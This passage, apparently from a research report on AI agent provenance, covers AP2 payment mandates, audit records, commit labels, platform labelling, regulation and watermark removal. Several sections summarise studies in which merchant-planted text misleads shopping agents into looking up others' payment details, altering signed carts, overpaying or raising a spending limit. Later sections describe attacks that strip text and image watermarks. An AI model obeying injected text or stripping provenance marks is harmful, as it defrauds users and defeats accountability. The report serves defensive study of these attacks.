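In a dispute, these records would show if an agent had bought two pairs or gone to another shop. Ordinary software can compare the purchase with the limits, and AP2 forbids leaving that check to a language model. However, the check covers only limits that someone set. The sample Checkout Mandate contains no maximum price, because price limits belong in the Payment Mandate, where they are optional.

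The records are weaker evidence of what the user wanted. The agent writes the drafts, and AP2 doesn't specify how it should work out the user's wishes, so the signature covers the agent's version of the request. The signature also may not be the user's, because AP2 lets a trusted agent provider sign with its own key once the user has approved. The sample open mandate names a provider's key. A merchant who accepts a provider's signature relies on the provider's assurance that the user agreed.

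AP2 is not yet an industry standard, but in April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the group that developed passkeys, announced that Google had contributed the protocol as a starting point for the alliance's specifications. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, has separately asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework is meant to let companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorised the agent to do.

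### Valid signatures on someone else's goal

Suppose a manufacturer's web page contains hidden text telling AI systems to rank its heat pumps first, and the analyst's agent obeys. The deployer's software then signs a record with the correct deployer, system prompt, policy version and hash of the report, even though the report serves the manufacturer's goal. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early security study of AP2, identified the same gap in payments, where mandates protect what an agent executes but don't constrain how it reaches its decisions.

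In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) measured how often this gap mattered. Their attacker was a merchant who controlled its own listings and carts, but not the user's request, the payment provider or the model. They tested AP2's unmodified sample agent for when the user is present, running it on small Google models from the line AP2's samples use by default.

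| Effect of the merchant's text | Success rate | Trace in the records | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up another person's payment details | 90% | In the lookup request | Blocks it |
| The signed cart differs from what the user was shown | 56% | In the cart | Blocks it |
| The agent chooses a dearer product because of a false claim | 73.3% | None | Asks the user to confirm the extra cost |

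These rates reflect a persistent attacker, since the researchers had refined the wording over several rounds against undefended agents. The third rate comes from a newer model than the other two. False claims worked on the older model only 23.3% of the time, and on one model from another company 1.2% of the time.

The first two attacks leave a mismatch that software can find, so the defence blocked them without rejecting any legitimate purchases. In the third attack, which contains no hidden command, the merchant might falsely claim, for instance, that the cheaper product has been discontinued. The agent accepts the claim and picks a more expensive one at the price the merchant displayed. The records are consistent because the error is in the agent's reasoning. If the user has signed a budget, the defence doesn't require confirmation for purchases within it, so a swap that stays under the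 budget would go unnoticed.

AP2's designers call preventing prompt injection "infeasible" in their security document, as quoted by Louck and colleagues, and rely on signed constraints to limit the damage when an agent is misled. But the sample agent that the researchers tested left those constraints empty. AP2's other sample agent, which makes purchases while the user is away, does limit the payee and the amount, but they have not yet tested it against false claims in a full purchase.

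Even a signed spending limit can differ from what the user asked for. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built their own testbed. In one demonstration, a user asked for a camera for no more than $50. A merchant who influenced the product information and a tool's answers got the agent to request authority to spend up to $80. The approval screen showed the higher limit but presented it as headroom for the checkout. The user agreed, and the merchant charged $80 with every signature valid.

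The camera attack also relied on an earlier prompt change that had weakened the rule for when the agent must consult the user. Aviv and colleagues recommend treating prompts as versioned releases, rejecting unapproved versions, and enforcing the spending rule in software outside the model. A recorded prompt hash would let an investigator see that the agent was running an unapproved version.

### What each record can support

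Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, offers a way to avoid reading too much into such records. This September 2026 working paper defines 14 kinds of claim that an organisation might make about an agent's work. For each one, it asks what supports the claim, what has to be true for that support to hold, and what the claim leaves open. These four matter most for the heat pump report:

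| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity: the record hasn't changed | Hash | Someone kept the record in a consistent format | Whether the record is true or complete |
| Provenance: a particular key signed it | Signature | The key is secure and belongs to the named signer | Whether the signer was honest |
| Approval: someone recorded a decision under a stated policy | Signed approval | Others can check the approver's identity and authority | Whether the approver understood the consequences |
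| Policy: an auditor compared selected records with a policy | Signed finding | The auditor read the current policy correctly | Whether the organisation complied |

In Brömme's example, an analyst approves an agent's action under version 1.3 of a numbered policy. The record names the analyst, the agent and the policy version, and contains a hash of the approved material and a link to the previous record. The analyst and two parts of the evidence system sign it. If the organisation later publishes the record's hash, the analyst will find it hard to deny or alter the approval. The record still wouldn't prove that the analyst had the authority to approve the action.

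Missing records are harder to deal with than altered ones. Brömme suggests measuring coverage as C = M / N, where N is the number of records that the rules require and M is the number of those that were found. If the agent's workflow should have produced 20 access records but the log contains 18, coverage is 90%. The investigator has to get the 20 from a source other than the log, such as the workflow's specification, because counting only the logged records would give 18 out of 18 and miss the gap. Even full coverage doesn't show whether the agent also took actions that nobody expected.

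In this model, prompt injection is partly a problem of reconstructing what happened. To explain the biased report, the company would need to know which pages the agent read, what instructions they contained, which policy checks ran and what the agent did next. Brömme would keep these records under separate control from the agents they cover, because an agent misled by an attacker may otherwise be reporting on its own work. An auditing agent doesn't fully solve the problem, since an attacker can mislead it too. The paper is conceptual and includes no tests of these ideas.

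### Why an attestation isn't permission

An attestation is a signed statement that something is true, such as "this script passed its tests". Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, considers when a company may act on one, for instance by merging the script that refreshes the heat pump figures. The paper gives several reasons for caution:

- **The source may not be qualified.** A testing tool can confirm that tests passed, but not that a person with the right authority approved the release.
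- **The statement may cover something else.** The tests may have run on an earlier commit, or a manager may have approved the work under an older policy.
- **Other evidence may contradict it.** One passing result shouldn't hide a failing result on the same point.
- **Circumstances may have changed.** Someone may have withdrawn the approval, or it may already have served its purpose.

Koch addresses the first problem by keeping a separate list of what each source can establish. If a piece of evidence is presented as establishing properties P, but its source is trusted only for properties S, then at most the overlap, P ∩ S, can count. In the strict version, the system rejects the evidence if P includes anything outside S. For example, it would reject a build record that was also presented as establishing human approval, even if the record's signature were valid.

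The other safeguards tie each decision to exact versions. The company fixes the policy and records its hash before checking begins, so nobody can relax the rules after a failure. An approval covers one action on one version for a limited time. Just before the merge, the system rechecks the script's hash, the policy's hash and the approval. If the agent has added a line since the developer approved the script, it blocks the merge. Managers can make an exception, but the record must show "waived" instead of "pass".

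None of this shows that the script is safe. The company may have written poor requirements, or an authorised person may approve something harmful. Koch distinguishes between permission to act, the action itself and an acceptable outcome.

Tests so far show only that software can apply these rules to prepared examples in the project's own code repositories. They don't show that the rules work with commercial coding agents or reduce mistakes in real projects. Koch cites two related efforts that have had more testing. Proof-or-Stop reports results against tampered receipts, and DEMM-Bench shows that checking only whether a log exists can lead to overconfident conclusions.

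### The case for recording policies anyway

A policy hash takes little storage and commits the deployer to what it promised. Suppose the analyst's company assures the client that its agent never uses other clients' confidential data, and a rival's sales figures then appear in the report. If the company had its policy hash time-stamped before the work began, it can't later produce a looser policy and claim that it applied. An honest company can also show that its policy banned using the data and that the agent broke it. Brömme adds that reviewers can then judge an action by the rule in force at the time, even if the company has since changed it.

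How easy it is to prove a breach depends on the rule. "A person must approve code before release" is easy to check if the records show the order of events and whoever keeps them is independent of the agent. A ban on using confidential data is harder to check, because the agent may have received the data through a tool that kept no log. Checking "Be neutral" requires judging the finished report, and two careful readers may disagree.

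Deployers also choose their own policies, so a company that fears blame could adopt rules too vague to break. It could record a strict policy and never load it into the agent, a risk that hardware attestation may eventually reduce. It could also refuse to reveal the policy text behind the hash, so a client who relies on a policy should get a copy at the start. A more complete record of the agent's work also holds more private information, which Brömme lists among the drawbacks.

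These are good reasons to write precise rules and to have someone other than the deployer hold the evidence, but they don't outweigh the benefits. Researchers have tested checking purchases against signed limits, with the mixed results described above. For reports like the analyst's, records that bind an output to a policy have only been proposed, and Liu and Yu's tests didn't cover compliance.

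## Who preserves provenance as files and text change hands?

The heat pump report loses most of its provenance even if no one tries to hide it. The colleague's screenshot leaves out the chart's manifest, the analyst's pasted paragraphs no longer match any signed record, and the developer's merge may drop the agent's name from the script's history. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several things that strip Content Credentials, including screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads. A program re-encodes a picture whenever it converts it to another format or compresses it to save space, and the person sharing the picture may not notice.

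Watermarks survive more of this handling, but the EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, describes two failures. Google's checker failed to recognise an AI image in a photo of a screen, and Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

### What platforms do to uploaded files

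For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it had a manifest, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the manifest. Only YouTube disclosed anything to viewers, in a description they had to click to see. The note called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

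One video can't give a reliable rate. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger audit the same autumn. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026, with more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, every platform except Instagram had improved.

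In the newest audit, *Drowning in AI Slop* (September 2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic picture and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools could make only one of the two, which left 17 files. The researchers uploaded all the files to three platforms and only the videos to YouTube, then checked for automatic labels a day later. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

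| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The two columns come from different tools and prompts, and the later test was small, so the size of Instagram's jump is uncertain. In March, part of the problem was that generators and platforms used different kinds of metadata. According to IPTC, which maintains a widely used photo metadata standard, Meta's tools recorded AI use in an ordinary metadata field, while OpenAI and Google put the same statement inside a C2PA manifest. Instagram seemed to read the ordinary field but not manifests, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex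 manifests. By September, Instagram labelled every file from OpenAI and Google, so either it now reads more kinds of mark or the generators write more of them.

In September, 18 of the 23 uploads that got no label had a machine-readable mark when they left the generator, so missing marks explain few of the failures. TikTok and YouTube labeled none of the OpenAI files, although both platforms say they use C2PA metadata to detect AI content.

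A platform's label also doesn't help much once the file leaves the platform. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts where they could and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original marks. The marks that OpenAI's and Google's own checkers look for mostly survived, which fits earlier evidence that watermarks withstand compression better than metadata does. TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded files, but the other platforms mostly didn't. Someone who downloads a labelled video from X and posts it elsewhere may therefore pass on a file with no readable metadata about its source.

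The same researchers examined 500 public posts by hand. Among the posts they found by searching for subjects such as war and floods, they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-generated or manipulated content that could pass as authentic. Only 14 had a platform label. Some of the people behind the other 29 may have removed marks on purpose, so ordinary handling may not account for all the missing labels.

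These results are only a rough guide for the heat pump chart, because the audits used public posts, not email or private messages, and mostly tested pictures and videos that platforms have promised to label. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require users to label AI content only if it looks or sounds realistic, or shows realistic scenes or people. A bar chart of invented sales figures doesn't meet these conditions, even though it could mislead a client more than an AI picture of a stranger.

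### How many generators add a mark

Platforms can't preserve a mark that the generator never added. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 19 (38%) and adequate deepfake labels in only four (8%).

The figures have probably improved since then. In September 2026, nine of the ten tools that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested added a machine-readable mark, and the tenth, Luma, added a visible one. But a sample of ten popular tools is poor evidence about smaller services, which have fewer staff to add marks and attract less scrutiny.

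Whether an agent's output is marked can also depend on how the agent reaches the generator. The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible logo nor a manifest, although the consumer app added both. An agent that makes videos would normally use the developer version. Audits that test only consumer apps can therefore overstate how much of an agent's output is marked.

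### Agent labels in commits

Coding agents label their commits through the author name or a "Co-authored-by" line in the commit message. GitHub introduced this line for people who program in pairs. It is ordinary text, without the cryptographic protection of a manifest.

Labels that credit a commit to an AI agent are usually right when they are present. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched for commits that named Claude, Cursor or Copilot as author or co-author, checked 500 of the results by hand, and found no mistakes.

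Whether a label appears depends on the tool and its settings. *Agent or Human?* notes that Claude Code lets users replace its label with any text and that Cursor lets users and administrators switch its label off. An administrator who wants tidier commit messages can easily leave a company's commits unlabelled. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026), OpenAI's Codex command-line tool left no mark until early 2026.

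Settings can also produce false labels. TechRadar reports that after a March 2026 change, Microsoft's VS Code editor listed Copilot as co-author of commits by people who hadn't used it, including some who had turned off its chat features. Microsoft corrected the detection error and, according to Rudra at It's FOSS, switched the label off by default. The new default prevents false credit, but code that Copilot did write will carry no label unless the developer turns the setting on.

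Merging can remove a label that the agent added. Developers usually submit an agent's work as a pull request, which proposes adding a group of commits to the main codebase. Many projects then "squash" the group into a single commit. If the heat pump agent made five commits under its own account, the main history will contain just one, which may name the developer as the author. The agent's name survives only if the new commit message keeps the co-author line. *The Ground Is Shifting* (2026) cites squashing as an ordinary workflow choice that can erase authentic history.

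The pull request's page may still name the agent, so an investigator should also look there, but it won't show who wrote each line. *Agent or Human?* cites a study in which 45% of merged Claude Code pull requests had gone through further changes, such as bug fixes.

### How many agent-written changes stay labelled

Researchers can measure this share only if they know which unlabelled changes agents wrote. They know this for the mathematical project in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, described earlier, because language models generated every commit. In that project, 28% of commits carried a label, but it is a single project with unusual working habits.

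Other studies look for agent work among the supposedly human pull requests in AIDev, a large dataset that sorts pull requests by whether an agent or a person appears to have submitted them. *AgenTag* (2026) found that at least 5% of the "human" pull requests contained a disclosure that an agent had helped. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) checked 200 "human" pull requests and found evidence of AI in 11 (5.5%). Both figures are minimums, because neither method can find agent work that left no trace.

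Searching for the names of AI tools leads to a different mistake, which is to treat every mention of a tool as evidence that it helped with the work. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) analysed 14,300 commits, of which 95% mentioned an AI tool but only 29.5% clearly credited one with generating or assisting the work. Most of the rest had messages such as "add Copilot support", which describe what the software does but not who wrote it.

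Once a commit loses its label, its content is weak evidence of whether an agent wrote it. *Agent or Human?* trained detectors on commits with the labels hidden, then tested them on 2.7 million commits, of which agents had labelled 5.9%. The detector with the highest precision found about half of the agents' commits, but only a third of its flags were right. In a batch of 10,000 commits with 590 from agents, it would flag about 880, of which about 590 would be recorded as human. A few of these apparent errors may be unlabelled agent work, so the detector's true precision could be somewhat higher.

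Much of the evidence came from the length of the commit message, which was typically 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for a human. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits only with human commits of similar size in the same project, their main detector did barely better than chance. *AgenTag* reports much better results from the text of pull requests, but its test contained equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, which makes flags look more reliable than they would be in most projects.

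Uncertainty about provenance can cause disputes. *Agent or Human?* describes one in which the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a 95-file pull request because it looked AI-generated. The contributor insisted that AI had only helped with autocompletion. None of the commits had an agent's label, and the available evidence couldn't settle the matter.

Some projects now ask contributors to disclose their AI use. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that Terraform, a widely used infrastructure tool, asks for a note in the pull request's title. Picoclaw requires contributors to choose between "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" and "mostly human-written". It is unclear how many contributors comply. A better safeguard for the heat pump script would be to have the agent's software write the label when it makes each commit, and have the company configure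 merges to keep it.

### What the EU requires of providers

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a way that software can detect. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how providers can comply. The European Commission says signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the law.

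The Code requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems. As long as no single technique meets all four requirements, signatories must use at least digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark for images, audio, video and text in formats such as PDF and Word. The heat pump chart would need both, and so would the report if the agent saved it as a PDF.

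Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, needs only one layer of marking because it has nowhere to hold metadata. Signatories must watermark it when it is longer than 200 tokens, even though the watermark may be less reliable than in a very long text. Providers may also add fingerprints or keep logs, but these don't replace the required marks.

When a signatory's AI system receives a file that already has a mark, the Code also requires the signatory to keep the existing metadata as far as technically feasible. Signatories may not intentionally remove it except for legitimate reasons, such as keeping the information accurate after an edit. They must tell users not to remove metadata deliberately, and may not offer or promote tools for circumventing marks. The manifest should therefore survive if the colleague edits the chart with a signatory's AI system.

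Ordinary image editors and websites that compress uploads have no such duty. The Code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce certain risks to society. As Rijsbosch and colleagues explain, the Act lists prominent labels for deepfakes as one possible measure but doesn't make them compulsory. EU guidelines on elections recommend but don't require that labels stay in place when people reshare content.

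The EU rules are strongest when an output is created and weakest when it changes hands, which is where the audits found most of the losses. Better watermarks could make up for some of this weakness. Under the Code, marks should survive changes such as screenshots, compression, cropping, paraphrasing and translation, but only as far as is technically feasible. That qualification matters a great deal for text, because text watermarks weaken quickly when people reword a passage.

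Even a mark that survives may contain little information. The metadata must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The names of the provider and system, the model's version and the time are optional. The Code doesn't require the mark to identify the deployer or the agent's goal or policies, and its rules for providers don't mention commit labels.

Article 50(4) also places narrow duties on the deployer, the company that runs the agent. Deployers must label deepfakes and AI text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, with special rules for text that a person has reviewed and taken responsibility for. An analyst who emails three paragraphs to a client probably isn't publishing them for that purpose, so the analyst has no clear duty under the EU rules to mention the agent.

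### Finding the right detector

A mark is useful to the client only if they can find a detector for it. Signatories of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* must provide detection free of charge, but companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if running the detector is expensive. Even then, regulators, journalists, researchers and some others do not have to pay.

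Under the Code, a client can also ask for a signed copy of a detection result, with a hash of the content and the time of the check, which would help in a later dispute. If a provider replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise old marks. A provider that closes without a replacement must hand its detector to the authorities so that people can still check old content.

In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 providers large enough to fall under California's similar law. The testers found no dedicated public detector for seven of them. Among the other six, only one company's detector recognised every image from its own AI tool. Anthropic wasn't in the test because it doesn't generate photorealistic images or video.

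The client also needs to know which company's detector to try. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, and the Code describes three main ways to do this:

- A standard connection lets one checking tool send a query to several providers and understand their answers.
- A public "signpost" in the content shows which detector to use.
- A group of providers runs a shared detector that other signatories can join.

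Providers may also propose another solution that works equally well. With any of these, a client would not have to upload the chart to one company after another. A signpost would require the least searching, but editing the file could remove it along with other marks.

The benefit will be smaller for text. Because text watermarks are less reliable, signatories may temporarily limit their text detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, researchers and fact-checkers. The client is not one of these experts, so a query about the three paragraphs could reach the right provider in February and still get no answer.

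### How California and China differ

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU rule. It applies to AI providers with at least a million monthly users. According to Compliance Week, they must offer a detection tool and put machine-readable disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio.

The act is more specific than the EU Code about what the hidden disclosure must contain. As passed in 2024, it requires the provider's name, the name and version of the AI system, the time and date, and a unique identifier, where feasible and reasonable. The provider can include these details directly or through a link to a permanent website. The client could then learn which system made the chart. The act doesn't cover text, so the pasted paragraphs need no mark in California.

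A 2025 amendment extends the California law to companies that handle content after it is generated. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must look for standard provenance data in uploads and make it available to users. They must not knowingly strip this data where keeping it is technically feasible. If California enforces these rules, they will address the main failure the audits found, and platforms may find it easier to preserve the data everywhere than to treat Californian uploads differently.

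China's labelling rules have imposed duties on platforms since 1 September 2025. Providers must put a hidden label in a file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number, and many kinds of AI content also need a visible label. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find one. If the metadata is missing but a platform finds other signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI output. The rules also ban people from maliciously deleting, altering or forging labels.

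The Chinese approach relies on metadata, which a screenshot removes. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. The rules also cover text, but someone who copies three paragraphs from the middle of a labelled report can leave the visible label behind.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark in text | Watermark, above 200 tokens under the Code | Not required | Metadata in text files |
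| What a hidden mark must show | Whether AI made or changed the content | Provider, system, version, time and identifier | AI status, provider and reference number |
| Duty on platforms to keep or read marks | The Code encourages keeping metadata | From 1 January 2027 | Must read metadata and label content |

None of the three requires a mark to identify the deployer or the person who gave the agent its task. A client who wants to know either would still depend on the deployer's records, which a later section covers.

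Enforcement has barely begun. According to Billo's guide for advertisers, *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), China's internet regulator took its first public action over missing labels in April 2026. Regulators appear to have announced no fines under Article 50(2) or California's act by early December, although Indicator judged that the seven providers without a public detector seemed to be breaking the law. Until regulators act on such cases, providers and platforms risk little by not fixing the gaps.

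## How well does provenance withstand deliberate removal?

So far, most marks have disappeared through carelessness. Someone who wants to pass the heat pump report off as their own will try to find and remove them, and their chances of success depend on where the provenance is recorded.

Anyone can delete a manifest, and the file then looks like the many others that never had one. An agent's name in a commit message is just as easy to delete. A watermark is somewhat harder to remove because it is part of the words or pixels themselves. Someone removing it has to change the content enough to destroy the pattern without spoiling the work.

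Someone who has only the report can't alter or delete the signed record in the deployer's log, but even the smallest change to the report breaks the hash match that links it to that record. A fingerprint of a chart's appearance may hold up better, because someone who wants a presentable chart has to leave it looking much the same.

### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under certain assumptions, "strong" watermarks are impossible for both text and images. A watermark is strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. A "weak" watermark survives only a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited number of words.

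The proof starts from the observation that an attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the output. A student with a watermarked essay doesn't need a paraphrase of it, because any essay that would get the same grade will do. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The attacker can judge quality. For a prompt x and any output y, they can find a score Q(x, y) between 0 and 1 for how good a response y is.
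2. The attacker can make small random changes, each with at least some fixed probability, ε, of leaving the quality as high as before.
3. The changes mix well. If the attacker rejects every change that lowers the quality, they can still get from any good output to any other. After enough steps, t, the place they have reached no longer depends on where they started.

By the theorem, if the detector's false-positive rate is f, the attacker can produce an unmarked output at least as good as the original with a probability of about (1 − f)/2, using a number of changes at most proportional to t/ε. If f is 1%, the probability is just under 50%. The probability is this low because this version of the theorem requires good mixing only for outputs of roughly median quality or better. A longer version extends the requirement to weaker outputs and raises the probability close to 1 − f, which is 99%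 in this example. The attacker doesn't need to have the secret key or to know which watermark the provider uses.

The attack works because, after t steps, the output no longer depends on the marked original and so can't depend on the key. The detector therefore flags it at the same rate as text from someone who never had the key. This is the false-positive rate, which is kept low to protect honest writers, so the attacker's output is rarely flagged.

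The theorem doesn't establish how large t is for a real report, and it could be so large that nobody would pay for the computing. The theorem also assumes a perfect judge. For the heat pump report, that judge would have to notice if a change had made a sales figure wrong. The theorem doesn't rule out weak watermarks either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack isn't very efficient, and they consider weak watermarks useful against people who make little effort, and for keeping AI text out of training data. But they expect better AI to favour the attacker, on the unproven principle that it is easier to judge whether an answer is good than to write a good one.

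The researchers also tried the attack on three text watermarks, using 200-token news passages. Average z-scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.2 before the attack and from 0.7 to 1.6 afterwards, below the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-4, asked to compare the texts on a scale from −1 to 1, rated the attacked versions slightly worse, at about −0.08 on average. The attack also removed two image watermarks, with slightly more damage. These results somewhat overstate how well an attacker would do, because the researchers ran the attack for long enough to bring the average detection score below the threshold, and an attacker without a detector wouldn't know when to stop.

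*CLUE-MARK* (2024), which proposes an image watermark, contains a related proof that no watermark can have all four of these properties: the detector recognizes marked images, it doesn't flag unmarked ones, nobody without the key can tell the two apart, and the mark survives every change that preserves quality. The last two conflict. If people without the key can't tell marked images from unmarked ones, replacing a marked image with an unmarked one preserves quality, so the mark would have to survive the replacement even though the detector must not flag the unmarked image.

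### Do the assumptions hold for text?

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions about mixing and judging in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. To test mixing, they edited texts repeatedly, then asked a language model which of two originals each edited text came from. If the edits had mixed well, the model would have been guessing. It was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models got the rest right. To test judging, they compared automatic judges with people's opinions of edited texts. The best judge scored 77% on F1, a standard accuracy measure. A judge's mistakes add up over a long series of edits.

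They then attacked three watermarks with seven kinds of edit and showed a sample of the successful edits alongside the originals to people, who preferred the original about 60% of the time. The table averages the results over the seven kinds of edit. KGW is the green-list watermark from Kirchenbauer and colleagues.

| Watermark | Removed at some point during the attack | Removed at the end | Removed at the end with quality intact |
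|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 38% | 24% | 10% |
| SIR | 59% | 44% | 17% |
| Adaptive | 13% | 10% | 4% |
| Average | 36% | 26% | 10% |

The most successful combination of edit and watermark removed the watermark without lowering the text's quality in only 49% of cases. The attacks could also be slow. One took 213 seconds per step, so a full run on one text could take almost six hours.

This is good evidence that the theorem's attack was impractical for text in 2025, but weaker evidence that text watermarks are hard to remove. A text can lose its watermark long before it stops resembling the original. With SIR, the attacks removed 44% of the marks while the models could still trace every text to its source. An attacker may also find a quicker method than the one the theorem describes. SIR and Adaptive also use the meaning of the preceding text, which is meant to help them survive paraphrasing.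 In Meta's more recent tests, described earlier, paraphrasing by a language model removed almost every watermark.

Harel-Canada and colleagues note that they had only ten volunteer reviewers, who saw at most 20 texts for each combination. They also note that better automatic judges could make the attack viable. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the 77% figure is probably out of date.

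Other researchers accept the theorem and aim for a limited guarantee. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced what it describes as the first image watermarks with certified protection against removal and forgery. Such guarantees generally cover changes up to a stated size, so they are compatible with the theorem, in which the attacker may make any change that preserves the output's quality.

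### Removal tests on images

The best-known public test of image watermarks was "Erasing the Invisible", a competition at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. According to *Competition 101*, the organisers' introduction, entrants received a folder of watermarked images and had to return them with the watermarks removed. Entrants in the "black-box" track received only the images, while those in the "beige-box" track also learned which watermarking techniques the organisers had used. The score combined removal with image quality, so entrants could not win by badly degrading the images.

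*A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*, by Ding, An and colleagues, describes a watermark-removal competition that drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the marks from at least 89% of the images while preserving high visual quality, and people checked the final rankings. These were skilled teams competing for a prize, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do in an afternoon.

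Watermarks have improved since then. In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) tested 32 of them against 34 kinds of alteration and attack, using 1,000 images from each of two collections. They measured how often a detector still found the mark when its threshold was set for a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. They calculated that threshold from theory instead of measuring it on unmarked images. No watermark withstood all 34 alterations and attacks. Many recent ones tolerated moderate compression, blur and small crops, but rotating the picture defeated many that were otherwise robust.

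The most damaging attacks used an image model to regenerate the picture, which left very little of any watermark that a provider adds to a finished image. Watermarks that a model builds in as it generates the picture held up much better, particularly Gaussian Shading and MaXsive. StegaStamp was the most robust of the watermarks added afterwards, but it changed the picture more visibly than its closest rivals. Attacks designed specifically to remove watermarks did the most harm to them relative to the visible damage to the image.

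Adding a second watermark can also erase the first. For most watermarks added after a picture is generated, applying the same method again effectively removed the original mark. Some designs that use a secret key survived if the second mark used a different key, and watermarks built in during generation were almost immune. A company that re-marks pictures it receives could therefore accidentally destroy a supplier's mark.

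These findings are discouraging for the heat pump chart. Charting software drew it, so no image model could have built in a mark, and any watermark belongs to the more vulnerable group. However, regenerating the chart could garble its labels and numbers, which a client would notice sooner than a slightly different cloud in a landscape. The benchmark didn't measure this advantage. The watermark is also only in this picture of the sales figures, and the figures themselves carry no mark.

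### Can removal leave a trace?

Someone who removes a watermark usually wants the picture to pass as ordinary, and removing the mark may not achieve that. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, first published in May 2026, Goonatilake and Ateniese tested whether software could recognise pictures that had been through a removal process. Ateniese also worked on the impossibility theorem.

Researchers trained a separate detector for each of six removal methods, using clean pictures and pictures the method had processed. At a target false positive rate of 1%, every detector caught at least 99% of the processed pictures. A single detector for all six methods caught 97.6%.

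They then tested five of the methods on 150 watermarked pictures each. A method succeeded on a picture only if it removed the mark, kept the picture close to the original, and evaded the detector.

| Kind of removal | Mark removed | Close to the original | Escaped the detector | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct changes to the pixels | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided regeneration | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
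| Simple regeneration | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes to an image model's internal version of the picture | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Many small edits, as in the theorem | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Only one of the 750 pictures passed. In this test, the model embedded the watermark during generation, which may explain why simple regeneration removed it only once. The test was also stricter than the theorem because it required pictures to stay close to the original, while the theorem allows a different picture of equal quality.

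To check that the detectors weren't relying on something trivial, the researchers converted every picture to the same uncompressed format. The results for the method that changes pixels directly stayed the same, while a test based on file size alone fell to chance. The researchers also tested five of the detectors on pictures that had gone through light, harmless versions of the same kinds of processing. The detectors wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 4% of these pictures.

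The detectors have limits, though. Each was trained on many examples of the removal method it was meant to detect, so the results don't show how well it would catch an unfamiliar one. JPEG compression, which most shared pictures go through, reduced detection to 70% for the method that changes pixels directly. In another test, Goonatilake and Ateniese adjusted pictures to fool one detector and succeeded with 99.97% of them, but a newly trained detector separated them perfectly from clean pictures. They also proved that a removal method could in principle leave no trace if it replaced the marked detail with exactly the kind of variation found in clean pictures, but nobody knows how to build such a method for real image models.

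False accusations are a more immediate problem. If one picture in 1,000 has had a watermark removed, only one in 11 flags from a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would be correct. The researchers recommend using the detectors for screening, not as proof. Even a correct flag wouldn't restore the lost provenance, because the client would learn only that someone had probably processed the chart in a suspicious way, not which model or company had made it.

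### The market in removal tools

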